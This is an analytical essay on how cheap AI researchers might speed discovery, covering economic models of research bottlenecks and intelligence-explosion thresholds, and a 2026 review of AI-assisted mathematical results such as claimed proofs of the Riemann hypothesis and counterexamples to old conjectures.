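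The Olympiad result can't be applied directly to AI. People who do well in contests also tend to have other abilities that research needs, such as choosing good problems and sticking with them for years. An AI system could match a future Fields medallist's score without them. The first artificial researchers could be better than most mathematicians at some parts of the job and much worse at others, so a single scale of quality may not describe them well.

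### When copies fail together

Two copies of an AI model have the same training and parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Their answers may still differ, because the software usually makes some choices at random. But if both copies lack a necessary technique, or their training inclines them towards the same dead end, a third copy will probably fail in the same way. Asking another person brings in a different range of ideas, which running the model again does not.

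Suppose a mathematician chosen at random has a 10% chance of solving each problem on a list, and different mathematicians succeed or fail independently. An AI model also solves 10% of the problems on average, but each of its attempts has a 50% chance of success on a fifth of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts at each problem | Share solved by independent mathematicians | Share solved by copies of the model |
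|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

The mathematician and the model would score the same on a test that allowed one attempt per problem. But a hundred mathematicians would solve nearly the whole list, while a million copies of the model would still solve only a fifth of it.

Shared strengths and weaknesses would also make progress less smooth. If the yearly outputs of N researchers all have the same pairwise correlation, ρ, their average output varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent researchers:

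effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the copies' results had a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, a million copies would fluctuate like about 100 independent researchers. Adding more copies would barely reduce the fluctuations further. A new model could also improve the whole pool in a day, whereas no human profession has replaced all its members that quickly.

Human researchers aren't fully independent either. They read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions, and Soviet and American mathematicians developed different strengths partly because they had so little contact. Copies of a model are less independent than humans, but how much less is uncertain. Their owners could narrow the gap by running several different models or by giving each copy a different approach to try. This would also prevent some of the duplication seen when rival human teams race for the same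 result, but it wouldn't help with a technique that none of the copies can understand.

### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty of METR (2026), considers artificial researchers that can make only the easier improvements to an algorithm. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are like robots that can reach only the lower apples, while humans work more slowly but can reach all of them. A robot and a person might each pick four apples but leave the tree in very different states, because the robot has used up the easy ones.

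The model has the following equation:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

- λ is the agents' reach, the share of the apples low enough for them to pick. (It has nothing to do with the λ for duplication in the idea production function.)
- x_H and x_A are the amounts of money spent on humans and agents.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which a dollar spent on each finds apples that nobody has picked.
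- The first term is the low apples that remain, which both humans and agents can find. The second is the high apples that remain, which only humans can find.

Spending more on agents shrinks only the first term. As x_A grows, the apples remaining fall towards a lower limit of (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H). Reducing that limit requires raising λ or paying for more human work.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and agents are ten times as fast per dollar. At first, a dollar spent on agents picks five times as many apples as a dollar spent on humans, since half the apples are out of the agents' reach. The agents' returns fall quickly as the low apples disappear. It pays to switch to humans once the next dollar would pick the same number either way, which happens when spending on agents reaches

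(1 ÷ r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ)r_H)]

Here the expression in square brackets is 9, so a ninth of the low apples remain at the switch. By then the agents have picked about 44% of all the apples, and adding more agents could pick at most another 6%. The table shows the share of apples picked for various budgets, given as multiples of the spending at the switch.

| Budget | Agents only | Humans only | Agents first, then humans |
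|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 44% | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 49% | 36% | 55% |
| 4 | 50% | 58% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 92% |

Cunningham and Shetty compare this to the race between the tortoise and the hare. Agents working alone are far ahead at first, but humans working alone overtake them at a budget of about three units. Their contributions also overlap, because each would have found some of the same low apples. With a budget of two units, the agents would have picked 44% alone and the humans 20%, but together they pick 55%.

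On these assumptions, making agents cheaper would matter much less than modestly improving what each of them can do. If they were a hundred times as fast per dollar as humans, rather than ten times, they would have picked 49.5% of the apples by the time it became cost-effective to switch. Raising their reach from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing their cost would bring the figure to 89%.

### One gain for each new model

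Economists' usual models of automated research treat AI either as a multiplier on human researchers or as a replacement for them. In both kinds of model, better AI makes progress permanently faster. The models can treat AI this way because they describe the state of knowledge with a single number, such as the stock of ideas already found. Cunningham and Shetty use two numbers, one for the low apples remaining and one for the high, so their model can represent a field that has run out of problems its AI systems can solve.

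A new AI model then produces a level jump. Its agents quickly pick the apples that the previous agents couldn't reach, and progress returns to the pace of human work. If earlier agents had cleared the lowest 50% of the tree and the new model's agents could reach 60%, they could pick at most another 10% of the original apples. Human researchers would continue to remove the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before, but fewer apples would remain.

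However many agents work on the problem, they can remove at most a fraction λ, their reach, of the apples that humans have left. At a λ of 0.5, the most they can contribute equals the human effort needed to halve the number of remaining apples. That maximum is 3.3 times as large at a λ of 0.9 and 6.6 times as large at 0.99. At a λ of 1, when agents match human reach, there is no maximum. Only then would more agents have the same effect as more humans in this model, and the simple argument from past insights would apply to them.

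Cunningham and Shetty estimate the agents' value in professional human labour, but give two figures for March 2026. In their introduction they put it at about one week for improvements to leading algorithms, and later at around a month, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. Even if one run of an agent is worth a week of a professional's time, a second run of the same agent doesn't provide a second week. The value also depends on the starting algorithm, because agents may find many improvements to one that only humans have worked on, but will find few in one that agents have already searched.

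A graph of total progress might not show separate jumps even if the model is right. Companies release new AI models often and keep improving the software around them, so many small steps could blend into a smooth curve. Different kinds of work also have trees of different shapes. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that agents will find it easier to improve prompts, which they can test cheaply, than the main training of a large model, where testing a change is slow and expensive.

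The model leaves out several things that could change its conclusions. It excludes the help AI gives human researchers, and it treats progress as depending only on thinking. It assumes that finding one apple gives no clue to where others are, although people can direct their attention to promising areas. It also assumes that human discoveries never bring new apples within the agents' reach. In mathematics they often might, because one new technique can make many previously hopeless problems routine. If so, human work and cheap agents would be more valuable together than the equation implies.

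The basic version also assumes that humans can reach every apple. This matters for the dispute about leaps because it excludes the artificial minds that Yudkowsky imagines, which could make discoveries that no human would. Cunningham and Shetty allow for such minds in a second version, where the agents work on AI itself and the apples they pick make the next generation taller. Let k be the extra height that each apple gives, and f the density of apples just above the agents' current reach. Without further human work, the agents' progress sustains itself only if f × k is greater than 1. Below that, each gain in height leads to a smaller one and the process dies out.

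This threshold resembles one that Yudkowsky used against Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come well before AI which is great at it. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the neutron population about 22,000-fold, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about 22,000-fold. A tiny change in the agents' reach could have a similar effect if it brought them to a denser part of the tree. But Cunningham and Shetty offer their second version only as a proof of concept and have no measurements of how many apples grow at each height.

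## What else limits research once minds are cheap?

Thinking is the only input to progress in both the apple-picking model and the argument from past insights. Most research also needs something else, such as a telescope, a colony of mice or time on a large computer. If the supply of this second input stays fixed while the number of minds grows, the effect on discovery depends on how well extra thinking can replace it.

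### Thinking instead of experimenting

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use σ% more thinking for each experiment. A standard formula then gives research output from the number of minds, M, and the number of experiments, E:

output = [½ × M^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

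M and E both start at 1, and the weights of ½ make them equally important at the start. Suppose the number of minds rises a hundredfold while experiments stay fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, and output rises to 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 100 + ½), or 1.98 times its old level. If σ is 2, the exponents are ½, and output rises to (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30 times its old level.

| Minds, with experiments fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.83 | Output at σ = 2 |
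|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 15 | 2,550 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 32 | None |

When σ is below 1, the term for minds shrinks towards zero as M grows, so the fixed number of experiments sets a ceiling on output. When σ is above 1, that term grows without limit, and so does output. When σ is exactly 1, output is √(M × E), which has no ceiling but grows much more slowly than the number of minds.

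Thinking can replace some experiments by helping researchers choose which ones to run. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and researchers propose just that many, with the sizes of the ideas following a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 2. A hundred times as many minds would propose 10,000 ideas. If nobody can tell which ideas are good without testing them, the laboratory still tests 100 at random and gains nothing. If the minds can rank the ideas perfectly, it tests the best 100, which are about ten times as large on average as those it tested before.

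In that second case output rises tenfold, and the typical discovery is larger because researchers never test the small ideas. The year's largest insight still accounts for about 9% of progress, as it did before. With unlimited experiments, its share would have fallen to 0.9%. A bottleneck can thus keep a field's progress lumpy when a larger pool would otherwise have made it smooth, although it doesn't make the largest insight any larger.

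### Computing power in AI research

In AI research, the second input is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so Whitfill and Wu could see how far the companies shifted from people to computers. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much computing per employee each time wages double relative to the price of computing.

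Their second estimate accounts for AI models getting larger. Tests on a small model may reveal little about the largest ones, so they counted experiments near the size of a company's leading models instead of raw computing power. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. This gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra minds achieve nothing without extra experiments. With equal starting weights, a hundredfold rise in minds would multiply output by about 35 on the first estimate and leave it unchanged on the second.

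We can't tell from the data which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would matter little. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed a lot, their second estimate could be badly wrong, because by fixing the ratio they in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed.

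Whether σ is above or below 1 affects whether AI systems that improve AI could accelerate without limit on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, such acceleration requires only that the gains from extra researchers outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as the field advanced. They consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced the same acceleration.

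A few months earlier, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, had argued against a low ceiling. It responds to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, which had used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that value, AI software could progress at most about six times as fast as it does now, however many artificial researchers were added. Forethought objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas in AI research it could change by a factor of thousands. The estimates also cover only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical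 one.

Another of Forethought's objections concerns Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world can now run far fewer experiments of nearly that size. If the number of these experiments were the main limit on progress in algorithms, that progress should have slowed, and Forethought argues that it didn't. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is as low as zero, but it doesn't show that σ is close to 1, because there may be a limit to how far researchers can manage with smaller experiments.

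Forethought estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, the ceiling would then be at least 32 times today's pace, and limited computing power would hardly slow progress at first. The lower bound on σ depends largely on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below about 30 times today's pace is implausible. Data could also limit progress, though Forethought argues elsewhere that software progress partly consists of needing less data.

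Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth will.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI already contributes enough to AI research to keep progress accelerating without extra people or hardware.

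1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. (Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability.) In the long run, then, doubling the effort doubles the efficiency.
2. Doubling the efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI.
3. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort in turn. That requires each point to make research roughly 15% more productive.

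Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by a little under half. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive, and spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

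Feedback could also cross the threshold and then stall. Suppose an AI system has two necessary parts that each use half its computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times as efficient makes the whole system only 1.98 times as efficient, as in the example with σ at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and on a graph it would look like a level jump.

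### Weak links

A research project consists of many tasks, and AI may do some extremely well and others not at all. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Economists call such tasks weak links because any one of them can hold back the whole project.

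Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links matter. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and they use a value of 0.3 for the American economy. At that value, machines that did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity would raise total output by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of the work, output would rise less than fourfold.

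These figures assume that people do no other work once machines take over their tasks. If people originally did all the work, were equally good at every task, and all moved to the remaining 5% of tasks, output could rise about 72-fold. Weak links therefore limit output much less when they depend on people who can retrain than when they depend on equipment or time. If AI takes over a chemist's calculations, the chemist can help run experiments, but can't make a year-long experiment finish sooner.

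Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. If automation continues as it has across American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is a preliminary draft and models the whole economy, so it is limited evidence about any one science. But it suggests that most of the acceleration comes late, when few weak links remain.

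*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which better technology both gets more research out of each unit of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Every task in the model is essential, so efficiency gains eventually reach a limit unless that share also shrinks. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments, which could stop progress even when AI can do every task.

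### Where cheap expertise is worth most

Someone must also decide which problems to give to the new minds. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) represents questions as points on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from this answer, so their work is worth less on more distant questions and nothing beyond some distance. Geniuses work out each answer from scratch, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance.

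Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, routine work loses all its value at a distance of 0.25, and a genius's cost is twice the square of the distance. Replacing a routine worker with a genius then adds 0.38 at a distance of 0.1, 0.88 at 0.25, and 0.5 at either end of the line. Scarce geniuses therefore add the most value where routine work becomes worthless, rather than on the most distant questions.

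When AI geniuses become available, human geniuses at first move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If the AI systems later become nearly as efficient as human geniuses, they may replace routine workers entirely. On this account, cheap expertise would first produce many modest results close to what people already know.

But the model uses each answer only for the question that prompted it. In research, an answer can become a new starting point, so many short steps could add up to a large advance. The model also assumes a manager who knows how far each question lies from existing knowledge, but nobody knows this for an open conjecture.

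### Mathematics and laboratory biology

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Mathematics has unusually weak bottlenecks because most of its costs are salaries. Suppose thinking accounts for 99% of the cost of research in mathematics and 50% in a branch of biology, and σ is 0.5 in both. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited thinking could multiply output by 100 in mathematics but only by two in biology.

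Biology also involves waiting. Cells take days to grow, mice take months to age, and a clinical trial may follow patients for years. If developing a drug takes three years of thought and seven years of experiments, instant thinking would shorten the total from ten years to seven. Better thinking could still help by improving the choice of drugs to test. If three in ten candidates succeeded instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs.

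Existing data can also sometimes replace new experiments. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had already determined, and it now predicts many others without laboratory work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast data-rich biology with physics, which has few unexplained anomalies to work on. They expect the returns to AI to vary by field and stage of research, with strong tools for design and subtler ones for generating questions. So a field's need for equipment is only a rough guide to how much cheap minds would speed it up.

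Mathematics also has the advantage that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. An AI system that completes only 0.6% of hundred-step proofs needs about 170 attempts on average to produce a correct one. If an expert took a day to check each attempt, finding a correct proof would take most of a working year. If software can check them in minutes, the failures use only computing time. A reliable check also gives developers a clear signal for training the next system. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration could begin in software, games and mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow.

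### Checking, choosing and understanding proofs

When proofs become easy to find, checking them can become the limit. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. After several years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not verify all the calculations. No journal could referee a thousand proofs a year if each took this much work to check.

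Suppose mathematicians spend 5% of their time checking each other's work. If AI did everything else and mathematicians spent all their time checking, they could check at most twenty times as many results as before.

Formal proof can raise this limit. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a precise language, such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. Nobody has to trust the author, so the proof can come from a person or an unreliable AI system. Hales led a team that finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, more than a decade after he started the project. AI systems that can write formal proofs would remove much of that labour.

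People must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A mistaken definition can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one, and the software will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Checking a statement usually takes far less time than checking a proof, although a statement in a new area may depend on hundreds of earlier definitions. If formal proof cut the human work of checking by a factor of ten, the limit in the example would rise from 20 times the old output to 200 times.

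Choosing problems is harder to automate. A computer can generate endless true statements, nearly all useless, so the number of new theorems would be a poor measure of progress. The difficulty of choosing hardly matters for well-known conjectures, because the owner of a million artificial mathematicians could assign thousands to each one, but it matters more for the new concepts and questions that start a branch of mathematics. A proof checker can't test whether a definition is worth making, and the definition's value may become clear only after others have used it for years.

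Formal proof doesn't provide understanding either. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases and prove that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any map. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005 that removed any serious doubt about the result. But it still relied on checking a great many cases, and mathematicians who wanted a simple reason why four colours are enough did not get one.

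Mathematics will advance no faster than people can read if they must understand each result before anyone can build on it. But if artificial mathematicians can build directly on each other's formal proofs, they could settle a century's worth of conjectures while human mathematicians were still studying the first few.

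## What has AI done to the rate of discovery so far?

In 2026, AI systems produced solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including some of the most famous. This is the first evidence of what happens to a field's rate of discovery when intellectual work becomes inexpensive. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR checked every public record of discoveries they could find for a change in the rate. They concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up, but they found no clear sign that algorithms were improving faster. Their data ended before the year's largest results.

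### Looking for a change in slope

METR plotted each record over time and checked whether the trend became steeper around January 2026, when AI could plausibly have begun to have an effect. The plots include every discovery, not only those credited to AI, so they capture unacknowledged help, and Cunningham and Rush didn't have to judge how important each announcement was. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but warn that mistakes probably remain.

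A few months of data also can't distinguish a lasting increase in the rate of discovery from a one-time jump in the total. The curve would steepen in the same way at first if AI were quickly using up a stock of easy problems.

The clearest change is in the number of papers. arXiv, the archive where mathematicians post new work, received 377 papers in combinatorics in January 2026 and 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, so the doubling took about six months. Unlike the journals in which Soviet and American mathematicians competed for space, arXiv doesn't have a fixed number of pages. But AI makes papers easier to write, and METR warns against treating the number of submissions as a count of discoveries.

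The records for algorithms look quite different.

| Measure | Record | Contribution credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the Gurobi solver | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 | None |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026 | One change that made the program 0.6% faster |
| Time to train a small language model (nanoGPT) | About 700-fold shorter from 2019 to 2026 | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
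| Time to train an image classifier (CIFAR-10) | Latest accepted record about 23% shorter than the one before | The latest record |
| Size of a compressed sample of Wikipedia (Hutter Prize) | No new record since October 2023 | None |

Stockfish provides the best evidence, because a tester runs every development version through 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. We can learn little from Gurobi about AI's effect in 2026, because the last release in the data dates from 2025. The nanoGPT record is ambiguous. There was little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September, and some of the later gains may have come from AI help that contributors didn't mention.

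METR finds the lack of acceleration puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Perhaps people spend less on AI in some fields, or the problems there suit AI less well. Companies may also keep their best improvements secret. Those they have announced were modest. In 2025 Google DeepMind said its system AlphaEvolve had made one operation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That operation must have taken only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved no more than that.

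Estimates of progress inside the companies are indirect. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes the company's researchers more than twice as productive. But METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

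The discovery of security flaws in software offers an example of sharp acceleration. The developers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed nine flaws in 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. Of the 15 flaws marked as AI finds, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21, so AI's finds tended to be less severe. The number of flaws above low severity still rose from two to 14, so the increase in minor finds did not come at the expense of more serious ones.

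### Problems chosen in advance

Lists of open problems are a better guide to AI's effect than counts of papers, because their makers usually chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. METR followed five older lists. By August, AI had helped settle two problems on those lists and half of another. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, showed no acceleration. Mathematicians had solved 17 of the 78, 13 of them by 2010, and nobody had credited AI with any.

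Ben Green's list shows how weak this kind of evidence can be. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians settled just under two of its problems a year. In the eight months after Green revised it in December 2025, solutions appeared for Problem 44, Problem 90 and half of Problem 100. AI contributed to the solutions for Problem 44 and half of Problem 100. At the old rate, mathematicians would settle an average of about 1.2 problems in eight months, and three or more about one time in eight by chance.

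The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions, provide a much larger sample. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. It listed 565 as solved and 652 as open when Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper Bloom cites for it. By that measure, solutions became more frequent in 2024 and again in 2026, when the number credited to AI rose sharply. Bloom warns against using his site this way, because a problem's status may change years after somebody solves it.

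METR has no good explanation for the rise in 2024, when AI could do little original mathematics. Bloom's site may explain part of it. He launched it in 2023 and added a comment section in August 2025, which built up a community of professionals and amateurs. The pool of people working on Erdős problems thus grew for reasons unrelated to AI's mathematical ability, and the same reasons could explain some of the later increase.

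Runs that give an AI system a whole batch of problems avoid this difficulty.

| Run | Open problems tried | Newly solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

The runs used different problems and budgets, so the rising percentages don't measure a trend. DeepMind's May run cost a few hundred dollars per problem and covered only problems already written in formal logic. Epoch also set a fixed budget. In January, DeepMind's system found old, forgotten solutions to nine other problems, more than twice as many as it solved itself. Some of AI's early success with Erdős problems therefore came from searching the literature.

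A failed attempt doesn't prove that a problem is beyond an AI model's ability. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, found that GPT-5.2 made little headway on problems it was told were unsolved. They learned to make it treat such problems as easier than they were. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem about divisibility for which nobody could find an earlier proof. According to Quanta Magazine, hobbyists and undergraduates using public models produced most of the new results until May.

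### The largest results and who has checked them

Several results in 2026 would have been major news from any human mathematician. The amount of outside checking varies widely.

| Result | Announced | Outside checks by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 20 May | Nine mathematicians assessed it in a companion paper, and others soon improved on it |
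| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 19 July | A check in Lean was complete by the next morning |
| A non-sofic group | By August | METR counts it as solved, but Green had not yet marked it so |
| Fluid "blowup" with an outside force | 8 September | The Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" settled and began a slow review |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | By mid-November, many of the formal proofs had not gone through the standard tests |
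| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted it on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | The organisations behind Lean certified the proof on 21 November |
| Fluid blowup without an outside force | 20 November | A full check still needed a data file that the mathematicians had not released |

The unit distance problem is about how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps, rules built from polynomials that send each point in space to another point. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, then the map never sends two points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the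 company's model Claude Fable to find a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three points to the same place (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

OpenAI's model Astra produced the non-sofic group. A group is a system of reversible operations, such as rotations, and it is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as anyone wants. Nobody had known of a non-sofic group before.

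The Riemann hypothesis has had the most elaborate check. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function, which control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, all lie on one line. Alpöge and Claude found the proof, and Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others compiled the code, used independent versions of Lean in case the usual one had a bug, and compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's shared library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

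No person has read the whole argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. In early December, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million Millennium Prize. The rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

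The fluid results concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. The question is whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents produced a proof that it can when an outside force pushes the fluid, a case the institute's rules allow. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

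Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in the company's coding tool, and OpenAI denied it. If the company is right, this was an ordinary case of duplication.

The number of results in OpenAI's October release is uncertain. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, whereas a report that Torres summarises gives 377. A rate of discovery based on these counts could be off by nearly a factor of two, even before considering whether the proofs are correct or important.

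### Were the insights larger than usual?

The time a problem stays open is a poor measure of the size of its solution. The Jacobian conjecture had stood for 87 years, but a single explicit map disproves it in three or more dimensions. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that people could check the answer but still wanted to be able to "tell a story" about it.

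The Yang–Mills result looks most like ordinary research done on a very large scale. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically sound by extending techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, saw no obvious obstacle to Balaban's programme except its complexity. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," he said. Witten expects the other half of the problem, which the proof doesn't address, to take much longer because there is no similar body of work to build on.

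OpenAI's October result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, also seems to combine existing ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford called it a "colossal shock", but said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it used many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. This fits well with Weitzman's theory of growth, in which the limit on progress is the ability to process possible combinations of ideas.

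OpenAI's unit distance proof made a less obvious connection, applying algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to a problem about points in the plane. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. The journal's standard is very high, but it publishes dozens of papers a year. Within days, mathematicians had used related techniques on other important problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers.

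Progress on the Riemann hypothesis can be measured by the error in a standard formula that estimates how many primes lie below a number x. The error is at most roughly x^θ, where θ depends on the position of the zeros of the zeta function. From the proof of the prime number theorem in 1896 until 2026, nobody could prove that θ was below 1. The quasi-Riemann result, if correct, showed that it is, and the Riemann proof showed that it is 1/2, which means the error for a 100-digit number has at most about 50 digits. No later proof can lower this value, because G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on Riemann's line. AI Impacts' formula for a discontinuity would require dividing by zero here, because the best proven bound on θ had not changed for 130 years.

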